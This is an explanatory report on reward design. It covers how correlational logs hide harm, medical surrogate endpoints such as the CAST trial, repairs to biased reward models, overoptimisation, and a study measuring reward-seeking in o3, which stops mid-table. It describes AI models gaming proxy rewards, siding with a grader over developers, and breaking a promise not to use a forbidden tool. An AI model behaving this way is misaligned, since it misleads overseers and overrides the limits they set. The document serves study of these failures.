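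Harm can depend entirely on what an agent does and still have zero correlation with it if the effect is symmetric. For example, an agent might control the humidity in an archive, where paper suffers if the air is too damp or too dry. Humidity is measured from its ideal level, and damage is the square of that number. If humidity is −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 equally often, damage is 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4. The correlation is zero because, as humidity increases, damage falls as much on the dry side as it rises on the damp side. If a new reward favours damp air, the agent pushes humidity above the ideal level and damage rises. A plot of the logged data would have shown this relationship.

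An *interaction* between two causes is harder to see in a plot. Suppose a boiler is damaged whenever exactly one of its two valves is open. If each valve is open half the time, independently of the other, damage occurs half the time whether a given valve is open or closed. Neither valve is correlated with damage, though together they determine it. *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (2026) develops a method that tests variables in groups to find such effects, though according to the paper they may not be common in nature.

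A *confounder of opposite sign* can cancel the correlation that a real effect would otherwise produce. Suppose a delivery robot crosses a lawn 3 or 5 times on a dry day and 1 or 3 times on a wet day, with all four cases equally common. Each crossing does one unit of damage, and rain adds four units.

| Weather | Crossings | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 3 | 3 |
| Dry | 5 | 5 |
| Wet | 1 | 5 |
| Wet | 3 | 7 |

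The correlation between crossings and damage is zero across the four cases because the robot stays in on the days when the weather damages the lawn most. Within each kind of weather, two more crossings add two units of damage. A designer can find this effect if the weather was recorded, but otherwise may never suspect it.

Finally, a *delayed* harm may occur after the log ends. If a cleaning agent pours a corrosive product down the drains and the pipes fail nine months later, a log of the first six months will show clean floors and no pipe failures. A longer log helps only if someone compares each month's failures with the cleaning done nine months earlier.

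Measuring too seldom can also hide a connection between two quantities. In Kennaway's example, the current through a capacitor is proportional to how fast the voltage across it is changing. If the voltage varies at random and someone samples both at long enough intervals, they look independent by any statistical measure. The connection is visible only in measurements close enough together to show the voltage rising and falling.

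### Near-cancellation in limited data

Exact cancellation may be improbable without a controller, but near-cancellation also leaves a correlation that a designer with limited data can't easily distinguish from zero. A correlation estimated from n independent records has a margin of error of about 2/√n, so the designer needs about 40,000 records to distinguish a true correlation of 0.01 from zero, and about four million for a correlation of 0.001.

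Uhler and colleagues asked how often such tiny correlations arise. They use a stricter condition called *strong faithfulness*, under which every correlation that the graph does not force to be zero must be larger than some margin λ. This includes correlations that remain after holding any set of other variables fixed. They generated 10,000 random graphs at each of several densities and drew the strength of every effect at random between −1 and 1. For graphs of ten variables with an average of two direct links each, the condition failed in these proportions:

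| Margin λ | Share of cases that violate strong faithfulness |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | nearly all |
| 0.01 | about 90 per cent |
| 0.001 | about 70 per cent |

These figures can easily overstate the problem. A case counts as a violation if even one of the many correlations in the graph is too small, but a designer may care only about the correlation between activity and harm. The figures matter more for a designer who runs a program over a log of many variables and relies on it to find every path by which the agent could cause harm.

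Some of these violations are just weak effects. In a tree, only one path joins any two variables, so nothing can cancel. Uhler and colleagues prove that, even so, the share of violations for a tree of p variables and a margin of λ is at least 1 − (1 − λ)^(p−1), or 63 per cent for 100 variables and a margin of 0.01. A designer might reasonably accept missing the weakest effects. Densely connected graphs are more worrying, because they have many paths between the same variables and strong effects can still nearly cancel. When the simulations excluded weak effects, violations became much rarer in trees but hardly changed in dense graphs. An agent in an office or a town also has many paths to any outcome.

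### Testing for independence after adjustment

A careful designer would probably test whether activity and harm are still related after accounting for the weather, the season and everything else on record. This is a test of *conditional independence*. Statisticians judge such a test by its *size*, the highest probability of reporting a relationship when none exists, and its *power*, the probability of detecting a relationship that does exist.

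Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove a limit on tests for a relationship when the variable held fixed is continuous, like temperature. If a test's false-alarm rate never exceeds 5 per cent, whatever the distribution of the data, then its probability of detecting a relationship is also at most 5 per cent, for every possible relationship and any number of records. The designer could therefore do as well by ignoring the data and raising the alarm at random 5 per cent of the time.

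No two days have exactly the same temperature, so any test has to treat days with similar temperatures as if they were the same. But activity and harm might both depend on temperature differences smaller than the gaps between the recorded days. They could then look directly related when they are not. A test that never makes this error can never detect a direct relationship, even when one exists.

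The theorem does not apply when the variable held fixed has only a few values, such as wet and dry, because the designer can test each group separately. It also does not apply when nothing is held fixed. The designer can then shuffle one column of the log to see how strong an association chance alone would produce, so a valid test can have power to detect an association.

For a continuous variable such as temperature, Shah and Peters propose predicting activity and harm separately from that variable, then checking whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated. The designer has to assume that both predictions are accurate enough, which is fair when activity and harm change smoothly with temperature. The method would still miss a symmetric effect like the one in the archive, because it tests for a correlation between the errors.

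For a designer, then, "no significant relationship after adjustment" means little until someone says which relationships the test could have detected.

### What a run of harmless trials establishes

Often there is no harm in the log at all, and so nothing to correlate. A simple calculation shows what such a record is worth. If each run causes harm with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n harmless runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

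$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If none of n runs causes harm, the *rule of three* gives an upper limit of about 3/n for the rate of harm, with 95 per cent confidence. Medical researchers use it for side effects that no patient in a trial has had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 and warns that finding no events does not show that a treatment is harmless.

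A thousand harmless runs are therefore consistent with a harm rate of up to 0.3 per cent. At that rate, a million further runs would include about 3,000 harmful ones. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the designer would need three million harmless runs. The rule gives only an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower or zero.

The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for patients of different ages. If only 50 of the thousand runs were in wet weather, the limit for wet weather is 6 per cent.

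All of this assumes that somebody would have noticed the harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it and how long they followed the patients. *Missing data as data* points out that if 99 per cent of a town's residents report no burglary, burglary there is at least rare, but the same report from only 10 per cent is much weaker evidence. An agent's log is often closer to the second case, because it records the agent's actions in detail but little of what happened afterwards.

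The limit also holds only for the policy that produced the runs, and not for one that further training has changed.

### When correlational tests do work

Suppose the owner of the garden with the shared water tank had varied the lawn's and vegetables' shares of the water, instead of always dividing it the same way, and had recorded how much was in the tank. Over three ordinary weeks with different shares, the lawn and vegetable scores would have had a correlation of −1, and the vegetables would have lost two points for each point the lawn gained. The owner could have found this in old records without running an experiment.

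This log is informative partly because it records both the harm, through the vegetables' scores, and the confounder, the amount of water in the tank. The owner's behaviour also varied for reasons unrelated to the health of the beds. No gardener was watering the vegetables from another source, so nothing violated faithfulness. The effect is also large enough to see in three weeks of data, though real, noisy records would need to cover a much longer period. Under these conditions, a correlational test can detect a failure of separability over the range of behaviour in the log.

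Variation is often the easiest of these to improve. *Leveraging heterogeneity for identifiability* (2026) tested how much cancellation interferes with learning causal graphs of 20 variables by adjusting the strengths of some effects so that they cancelled exactly. This caused more errors when the method learned from a single dataset, but made at most a marginal difference when it learned from five or more datasets with different graphs. A designer with logs from several warehouses might see a similar benefit, since robots and people are unlikely to offset each other equally well in all of them. Logs from several buildings with equally good thermostats would not help in this way.

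A correlation that does appear is useful even when these conditions are in doubt. By the Markov condition, a real association between activity and harm has a causal explanation, though not necessarily the one the designer fears. The agent may be causing the harm or responding to earlier harm, or something else may be causing both. The way people collected the records can also create an association, for instance if the log contains only weeks that led to complaints.

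Some correlations will suggest harm where there is none. Spirtes and colleagues quote an example that the statistician Udny Yule published in 1903. Suppose half of all fathers and sons have some trait, but only a tenth of mothers and daughters do, and nobody inherits it. In the combined records, 43 per cent of the children of parents with the trait have it too, against 30 per cent of children overall. The trait looks hereditary, but the correlation disappears when the records are separated by sex.

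Missing a real harm is much worse than checking an alarm like this. A designer who screens with correlations can therefore flag possible harms on weaker evidence than a scientific journal would accept, then follow up with a randomised test where that is safe.

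## What did medicine learn from judging drugs by correlated markers?

A strong correlation can mislead a designer as badly as the absence of one, and the best-documented cases come from medicine. Doctors want to know whether a drug helps patients live longer or feel better, but finding out can take years and thousands of patients. Many trials therefore measure a *surrogate endpoint*, something quicker or cheaper to observe that researchers expect to predict the benefit, such as blood pressure in place of strokes or tumour shrinkage in place of survival. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) report in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* that between 17 and 78 per cent of trials use a surrogate as their main outcome, depending on the disease and the definition.

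In the language of reward design, the surrogate (or *marker*) is the proxy, the patient's health is the true reward, and giving the drug is a change of policy. Sometimes the proxy works. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) gives the example of Jardiance, which US regulators approved for diabetes because it lowered blood glucose. Later results showed that it also reduced cardiovascular deaths. Regulators approved another drug, aducanumab, because it reduced plaque in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, but later results showed no benefit to patients and the manufacturer withdrew it. Some heart drugs improved the marker but harmed patients.

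### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, some patients have premature beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. These patients are more likely to die suddenly, and doctors often gave them drugs to suppress the beats. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, note that ventricular arrhythmia predicted cardiac death independently of poor function in the left ventricle. The correlation had survived adjustment for an obvious confounder, but nobody knew whether suppressing the beats would prevent deaths.

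The trial enrolled patients with at least six premature beats an hour and few or no symptoms. According to the investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients first tried one or more of the drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine, which suppressed the arrhythmia in 1,727 of them, about 75 per cent. The main comparison included only these patients, each randomly assigned to an active drug or a placebo. This made it a favourable test of the surrogate, since a drug had already suppressed the arrhythmia in every patient compared.

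Patients on encainide or flecainide died at more than twice the rate of those on placebo, over an average of ten months in both reports:

| Report | Deaths on encainide or flecainide | Deaths on placebo |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 22 of 725 (3.0%) |
| 1991 | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) |

The investigators stopped using both drugs in 1989. They ended the moricizine part of the trial in August 1991 because of excess deaths, according to Veeva's copy of the trial's registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. Doctors had already been prescribing such drugs for years. Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, say that thousands of people had died from the mistake before anyone discovered it.

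In the 1991 figures, arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to control, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Other heart problems killed 17 and 5 respectively. Echt and colleagues found no difference between the groups in non-fatal events such as fainting, heart failure and repeat heart attacks, so anyone watching only for these events would have missed the danger.

How the drugs caused deaths remained unknown. If premature beats were only a sign of a damaged heart, suppressing them should have made no difference to deaths. Because patients were assigned to the drugs at random, the excess deaths show that the drugs did harm, but not whether they did so by suppressing the beats or in some other way.

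### A perfect correlation with the wrong sign

A small example shows how a marker can track the outcome perfectly and still recommend a harmful drug. Let T be 1 for treated patients and 0 for the others, U a patient's underlying health, S the marker and Y the outcome, with higher values better. Suppose

$$S=T+U,\qquad Y=S-3T.$$

| Treatment, T | Health, U | Marker, S | Outcome, Y |
|---|---|---|---|
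| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 | 8 | 9 | 6 |

Within each group, the outcome rises by exactly one point for each point on the marker, so the correlation is 1. It is still 0.76 across all four patients. But treatment raises the average marker from 6 to 7 and lowers the average outcome from 6 to 4. A trial that measured only the marker would favour the drug.

Causal separability fails here because the drug has a direct path to the outcome that bypasses the marker. If S is the proxy return and Y the true return, the value of the wider system is Y − S = −3T. Treatment raises the proxy by 1 and lowers the value of the wider system by 3. No one could have learned this from records made before anyone took the drug, because the marker and the outcome are identical when T = 0.

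Baker and Kramer (2003), in *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make*, make the same argument with a graph. They plot the outcome against the marker, with a straight line for each treatment group. A perfect correlation puts every patient on their group's line, but the two lines can differ. When they do, treatment affects the outcome both by changing the marker and by moving patients to the other line, and the second effect can outweigh the first.

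Baker and Kramer apply this to adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Suppose a drug halves the share of people with an adenoma from 40 to 20 per cent, but raises the share of adenomas that become cancerous from one in ten to three in ten. Cancer then rises from 4 to 6 per cent, even if every case begins with an adenoma. They do not claim that any drug has this effect on adenomas, but they point to a trial of finasteride in which men on the drug were less likely to have prostate cancer but more likely to have the high-grade form. That pattern makes the total number of cancers an unreliable guide to deaths, though it does not show that deaths rose.

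### Prentice's criterion

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal test of whether a marker can stand in for an outcome. His main condition is that, once we know a patient's marker, knowing their treatment tells us nothing more about their outcome:

$$P(Y\mid S,T)=P(Y\mid S).$$

This means that the two lines on Baker and Kramer's graph coincide. The worked example doesn't meet the condition, because a treated patient's outcome is 3 points lower than an untreated patient's with the same marker. Researchers can check the condition by testing whether knowing the treatment improves a prediction of the outcome from the marker. They need a trial that measured both the marker and the outcome, so they can't check it in a new trial that measured only the marker.

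Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023) explain in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* that even a randomised trial can mislead when a drug is judged by a marker. The trial assigns treatment at random, but the marker is measured after treatment, so treated and untreated patients with the same marker value may not be alike. In the example, a treated patient with a marker of 8 has an underlying health of 7, while an untreated patient with the same marker has an underlying health of 8.

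Passing the test does not make a drug safe either. Baker and Kramer warn that a treatment can cause harm after researchers measure the marker, and that the marker may not predict this harm even when the lines coincide. For instance, a marker that predicts cancer perfectly may not predict later liver damage.

### The surrogate paradox

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, showed that a treatment can make an outcome worse even when it improves a marker and the marker improves the outcome. They called this the *surrogate paradox* and showed that it can occur with markers that meet several of the formal criteria then in use. VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, traced the paradox to three possible sources.

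The treatment may have a *direct effect* on the outcome that bypasses the marker, as in the worked example. The paradox occurs only when this effect outweighs the gain through the marker. If the second equation were Y = S − 0.5T, patients would gain half a point overall.

*Confounding* can also produce the paradox. If good underlying health raises both the marker and the outcome, the two may be positively correlated even though raising the marker does harm.

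The third source is a *lack of transitivity*, where the treatment improves the marker in different people from those whose outcome depends on it. Suppose everyone starts with a marker of 10. A drug raises it by 2 in half of the patients, whose survival doesn't depend on the marker, and lowers it by 1 in the other half, for whom each point adds a month of life. The average marker rises by half a point, but the average patient loses half a month. This happens without any direct effect or confounding. A proxy averaged over many users could fail in the same way if an agent raised it for people who gained nothing from the increase and lowered it for people who depended on it.

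*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) sets out three conditions that together rule out the paradox. The paper requires that:

- patients with higher markers tend to have better outcomes within a treatment group;
- treatment makes it at least as likely that a patient's marker exceeds any given level;
- treated patients do better than untreated patients with the same marker.

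The drug in the first example fails the last condition. The drug that helped the wrong half of the patients fails the second, because it leaves half of them below 10 when none were before, so a higher average is not enough.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a marker that fails one may still lead to the right answer. A more serious limitation, as Hsiao and colleagues point out, is that researchers can check all three only in a study that measured the outcome. They must then assume that the relationship between marker and outcome will hold in the next study, which may involve different patients or a different way of giving the treatment.

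### Comparing effects across many trials

A better check is whether treatments that improve the marker more also improve the outcome more. Buyse et al. (2000) developed a way to do this using data from many randomised trials. Each trial gives an estimate of the treatment's effect on the marker and another of its effect on the outcome, and researchers examine how the two vary together across trials. Stijven and Gilbert (2025), in *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices*, say that the field regards this framework as the gold standard. It compares the effects of interventions, whereas a correlation among patients shows only that people with better markers tend to do better.

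Even a strong correlation between effects leaves some risk. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues describe measures of that risk which assume that the two effects follow a joint normal distribution across trials. Let β_S and β_Y be the average effects on the marker and the outcome, σ_S and σ_Y their standard deviations, and ρ their correlation. If a new treatment truly changes the marker by s, its chance of harming the outcome is

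$$P(\Delta_Y<0\mid\Delta_S=s)=\Phi\left(-\frac{\beta_Y+\rho\frac{\sigma_Y}{\sigma_S}(s-\beta_S)}{\sigma_Y\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\right),$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

A new drug's chance of doing harm can depend more on how much earlier treatments improved the outcome than on how closely the marker and the outcome were correlated. Suppose earlier treatments raised the marker by 1 and the outcome by 0.2 on average, and their effects on the two had standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. A new drug that raises the marker by 0.5 has about a 72 per cent chance of doing harm. It would have to raise the marker by about 1.57 to bring that chance down to 5 per cent. If the correlation were only 0.3 but earlier treatments had improved the outcome by 3 on average, a drug that raised the marker by 0.5 would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of doing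 harm.

Hsiao and Parast relax the assumption of joint normality. They estimate how the curve linking marker to outcome varied across earlier trials, generate many plausible curves for the new trial, and calculate the proportion for which the treatment is harmful. They call this proportion the *resilience probability*, a confusing name because a low value is reassuring. When there is only one earlier study, Hsiao, Tian and Parast instead ask how far the curves would have to shift for the treatment to be harmful. The researcher then has to decide how large a shift is plausible.

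All these methods need good evidence from earlier trials. *Bias in Meta-Analytic Modeling of Surrogate Endpoints in Cancer Screening Trials* (2025) shows that uncertainty in each trial's estimates can make a surrogate look better than it is. The earlier treatments also have to resemble the new one. Baker and Kramer note that statins and combined hormone replacement therapy both lower cholesterol, but statins reduce heart disease while the hormone therapy increases it. However many statin trials researchers had used, they would have wrongly predicted that the hormone therapy reduces heart disease.

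### Recording harm as well as the marker

Trials that rely on surrogates are often small and short, which makes them poor at finding harm. If the arrhythmia trial had enrolled 100 patients per group, the 1989 death rates would have produced about eight deaths on the drugs and three on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In 2024 Manyara and colleagues published two reporting guidelines for trials that use surrogates, SPIRIT-Surrogate for trial plans and CONSORT-Surrogate for reports of completed trials. SPIRIT-Surrogate advises researchers to consider recording the outcome that matters to patients even when the trial is too small to establish the treatment's effect on it. Such data can reveal harms and help others validate the surrogate. But the guideline doesn't require anyone to change a trial's design, so researchers still decide whether to collect the data.

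The equivalent for an agent would be to log possible harms during every test, even when each is too short to give a clear answer by itself.

### Where the analogy weakens

A drug's chemistry is fixed, so any harmful side path is there by accident. Training, however, can select a harmful path because that path raises the proxy. Medicine involves some selection too, since companies can choose which compounds to develop by their effect on a marker, but no compound changes in response to the result.

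The risk formula is likely to be too optimistic for a trained agent. It assumes that the new treatment is a typical member of the same population as the old ones, whereas training selects the new policy for its high proxy score. True return can also fall while a strongly optimised proxy keeps rising, so an unusually large gain may be a warning. With a positive correlation, however, the formula implies that a larger gain on the marker always makes harm less likely.

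Online platforms are a closer comparison, because they repeatedly adjust ranking algorithms to improve short-term measures. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with experts from 15 platforms. Most participants thought that changes that help in the short run seldom hurt in the long run. In 200 Netflix experiments, the two-week and two-month results would have led to the same launch decision 95 per cent of the time.

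The exceptions included changes to content quality. Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking formula for a random group of users. The terms for clickbait and pages built to carry adverts had the biggest effect. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Participants generally preferred surrogates learned from experiments to those learned from observational data, partly because of confounding. But the long-run measures in this work are mostly business results, such as how many people use a service each day, so agreement between short-run and long-run activity gives little evidence about harm to users that neither measure includes.

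Medical researchers also have an advantage over an agent's designer, who may not know which outcomes to measure. The arrhythmia trial could expose a bad surrogate because death is easy to define and the investigators counted it.

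## Which tests can reveal the harm that correlations miss?

The arrhythmia trial showed that the drugs were harmful because the investigators gave them to some patients, withheld them from others and counted the deaths. A designer can do something similar by training an agent on a proxy and measuring the results. People who repair faulty rewards often rely instead on scoring the proxy on a fixed set of examples, which is easier, but the scores can look the same whether a repair has worked or made things worse.

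### When repairing a reward moves the problem

Many developers train language models against a *reward model*, a second model that learns from people's comparisons of answers to predict which ones they will prefer. Reward models often favour long answers, so a developer may subtract a penalty for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, study cases where such a correction leads training to exploit another feature that the reward model wrongly favours, such as confident wording. They call a feature *spurious* if it makes no difference to the true reward when the other features are held constant.

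Their classification compares the policy trained on the original reward with the policy trained on the repaired one. The outcome depends on how true return changes and on whether any spurious feature other than the one the developer targeted also changes.

| True return | No other spurious feature changes | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful repair | Contaminated success |
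| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The outcome can also depend on the data the developer used to design the repair. For example, a length penalty estimated from people's judgements might succeed where one estimated from a language model's judgements fails.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of examples, the *audit distribution*, can reliably distinguish a successful repair from a contaminated success, a substitution or an overcorrection. Their proof represents each answer as three numbers, which we can think of as length, confidence and correctness. The true reward is correctness alone. The proxy is the sum of all three, and the repair removes length from the sum.

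Training subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, equal to β times the *KL divergence*, a measure of how much the two policies' probabilities differ. Because of this penalty, the effect of rewarding length depends on how often the reference policy's long answers are correct. If they are often wrong, rewarding length makes answers less correct, so removing that reward helps, but removing it does damage if they are often right.

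Suppose the three numbers are normally distributed with a variance of 1. Under the reference policy, let ρ₁ be the correlation of length with confidence, and ρ₂ the correlation of length with correctness. The repair then changes average confidence by −ρ₁/β and true return by −ρ₂/β. With β = 1, four reference policies give four different outcomes:

| ρ₁ | ρ₂ | Change in confidence | Change in true return | Outcome |
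|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful repair |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four cases have the same audit examples, proxy and repair, so every score computed from them is the same too. Knowing the true reward of each audit example doesn't help, because it doesn't show which answers the trained policy will give. The classification is rather strict, because any change in another spurious feature counts, even one a developer might welcome, such as the fall in confidence in the contaminated success.

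The proof relies on audit examples that differ from the reference policy's own answers. If the examples come from that policy, a developer who knows β can estimate how the trained policy will behave by giving more weight to answers with high proxy scores. This estimate is unreliable when training favours answers that the reference policy seldom gives.

Scores based only on rankings also miss the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, but it doubles the reward gained by moving away from the reference policy, while the penalty for moving away stays the same.

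### What happened when researchers trained on repaired rewards

Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, against a reward model with different penalties for length. They deducted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) and ran each version four times.

| Average result | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
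| Multiple-choice accuracy | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Stated confidence in trivia answers | 80% | 82% | 84% |

Trivia accuracy fell after training with the penalty but did not change after training without it, so the penalty must have caused the fall. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed this and called the repair a success.

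The experiment gives better evidence that the penalty did harm than that it redirected training towards confidence. Accuracy fell by 15 points, while confidence rose by only 4. Lamparth and colleagues did not directly test whether the trained model relied more on confident wording to score well. They also used only one language model, one reward model and one training dataset.

They then tested two published repairs for length bias with *best-of-N selection*, in which a language model writes N answers to a prompt and the reward model picks one. This imitates the effect of training with much less computation. Across all answers to one set of prompts, one of the repairs cut the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N selection compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average strength rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116.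 With one of the five reward models, the accuracy of the chosen answers to school mathematics problems fell from 71.5 to 67.9 per cent. On general prompts, the repair made the chosen answers worse with two reward models and better with two others.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a developer can identify the outcome by measuring true return and every untargeted spurious feature under both trained policies. This follows almost directly from how the outcomes are defined, but it is still useful advice about where to measure. They recommend running best-of-N selection or a short training run with at least two reference policies of different origins, and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough to establish a successful repair. Twelve found an improvement in trained policies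 but did not report what happened to the other features.

### Randomising the policy

The most direct interventional test is to give randomly chosen runs a new policy, keep the old policy for the rest, and compare the harm. This estimates the average effect of changing the policy. Because the runs are chosen at random, the weather and other confounders can differ between the groups only by chance.

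The delivery robot's damage to the lawn did not show in the log because the robot crossed less often on wet days. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot crosses once or five times a day, whatever the weather. If half the days are wet, rain adds an average of two units of damage a day, so total damage averages 3 units with one crossing and 7 with five. The difference of 4 units is the damage that the four extra crossings cause.

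Randomisation does not stop people from compensating. If the designer randomly assigned busy and slow weeks in the warehouse, people would still adjust their care, and the average number of collisions would be the same in both. The designer has to test quieter robots to discover that they cause more collisions, because a trial's result applies only to the policies it included.

Rare harms require very large trials. If the harm rate is p₀ under the old policy and p₁ under the new one, the number of independent runs needed in each group is about

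$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\,]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}.$$

The value 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5 per cent, and 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. To detect a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, the designer needs about 23,500 runs in each group, or 47,000 in all. Detecting a rise from 1 to 2 per cent takes about 2,300 runs in each group, while detecting a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 per cent takes about 235,000.

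### Raising optimisation strength in steps

A designer can also optimise the proxy gradually harder while tracking a separate measure of true reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao and colleagues, did this with a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold score first rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, then levelled off or fell with further optimisation.

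Such a curve shows where the separate measure peaks for one proxy, one reference policy and one training method. It can reveal harm only if the measure includes that harm and nobody has used the measure to train or select the policy. In the first garden, a curve of total plant health starts falling with the first increase in the lawn's share of water, while a curve of the lawn's health alone rises throughout. The steps also have to go past any threshold at which harm begins.

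Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how far training should go when the proxy comes from a limited number of human comparisons. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain in true reward can be no more than

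$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The amount of data limits the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the policy can't do better than pick the best relevant one. The divergence also limits the gain, because picking the best of more answers takes the policy further from its starting point.

If p is 1 per cent, 300,000 comparisons limit the gain to about 4.17σ, and doubling the number of comparisons raises the limit only to about 4.33σ. With 300,000 comparisons, the limit stops rising once K reaches about 8.7. Training beyond that point risks harm without raising the limit. But the formula gives only an upper limit, so we cannot use it to tell when true reward will start to fall.

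Aouad and colleagues tested this relationship with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies, and it explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in their results. As in the earlier work, the gold score came from a reward model. Experiments like these show when a proxy departs from the gold model, but can't reveal harm that the gold score also leaves out.

### Holding a suspected pathway fixed

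When compensation may be hiding an effect, the designer can block the compensation. In the warehouse, loudspeakers could play robot noise at a constant volume so that people can't hear how busy the robots are. People would then take the same care however busy the robots were, and the extra collisions caused by busier robots would become visible. In the courtyard, giving the clean-up crew an evening off would show how much packaging the delivery agent leaves behind.

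This identifies the effect of activity at one fixed level of care. The designer has to assume that the loudspeakers affect collisions only by keeping care constant, which would be false if the noise also tired people. The effect might also differ if people took more or less care.

Reward models can be tested in the same way. Lamparth and colleagues describe an audit in which another group rewrote answers without changing their length, then scored them with the reward model used in the length-penalty experiment. The group tested 17 features and found 10 that the reward model scored higher but a separate language-model judge rated worse. These included triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official. Because length stayed the same, it could not explain the higher scores. However, a trained policy will not necessarily learn to exploit every fault an audit finds.

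### Looking for incentives in a diagram

A designer can look for some kinds of harm before building anything. A *causal influence diagram* is a causal graph that also marks the agent's decision and its reward. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to find *instrumental control incentives*, which are cases where an agent could influence a variable as a way of getting more reward. If the agent makes a single decision, a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable, to the reward.

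In the office example, clearing cups changes the staff's habits, their habits change the supply of dirty cups, and the supply changes the robot's reward. The designer can therefore see from the diagram that the robot could benefit from making the staff less tidy.

An agent can also cause harm without an incentive to do so. Breaking the vase does not affect the robot's reward for moving the box, so no chain of arrows leads through the vase to the reward, but the robot breaks it anyway. To find such side effects, the designer has to follow the arrows from the decision to everything that matters, including things that do not affect the reward.

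The method depends on a correct diagram and doesn't show how large an effect is. A chain means only that an incentive is possible, and the incentive may be negligible in practice. If a chain looks dangerous, the designer can try a path-specific objective, which removes the reward an agent gains through that chain.

### Testing whether a model follows its grader

An intervention can sometimes settle a question that even unlimited observation can't. During training, an automated *grader* scores a language model's work. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that does what the developers want behaves identically to one that does what it expects the grader to reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a way to tell the two apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint project of OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that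 tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

They changed those beliefs by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that prefers some feature f, such as a particular coding style, and developers who prefer the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents said nothing about how AI models behave, so that the copies would have no behaviour to imitate. If R is how often a copy's work has feature f, G is the grader and D the developers, then

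$$\text{gap}=R(G\text{ prefers }f,\ D\text{ prefers not-}f)-R(G\text{ prefers not-}f,\ D\text{ prefers }f).$$

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The test works only if the two parties disagree. In early trials, the documents described only one party's preference, so the results did not show which party a model had learned to please. One model that Højmark and colleagues had trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a coding style after training on documents that said EU law required it, and its written reasoning was that the leadership must support EU law. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but models sometimes treat such statements as a test and choose whatever they predict the tester wants.

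Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved early and late in a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but can finish the work only by using it. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
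|---|---|---|---|
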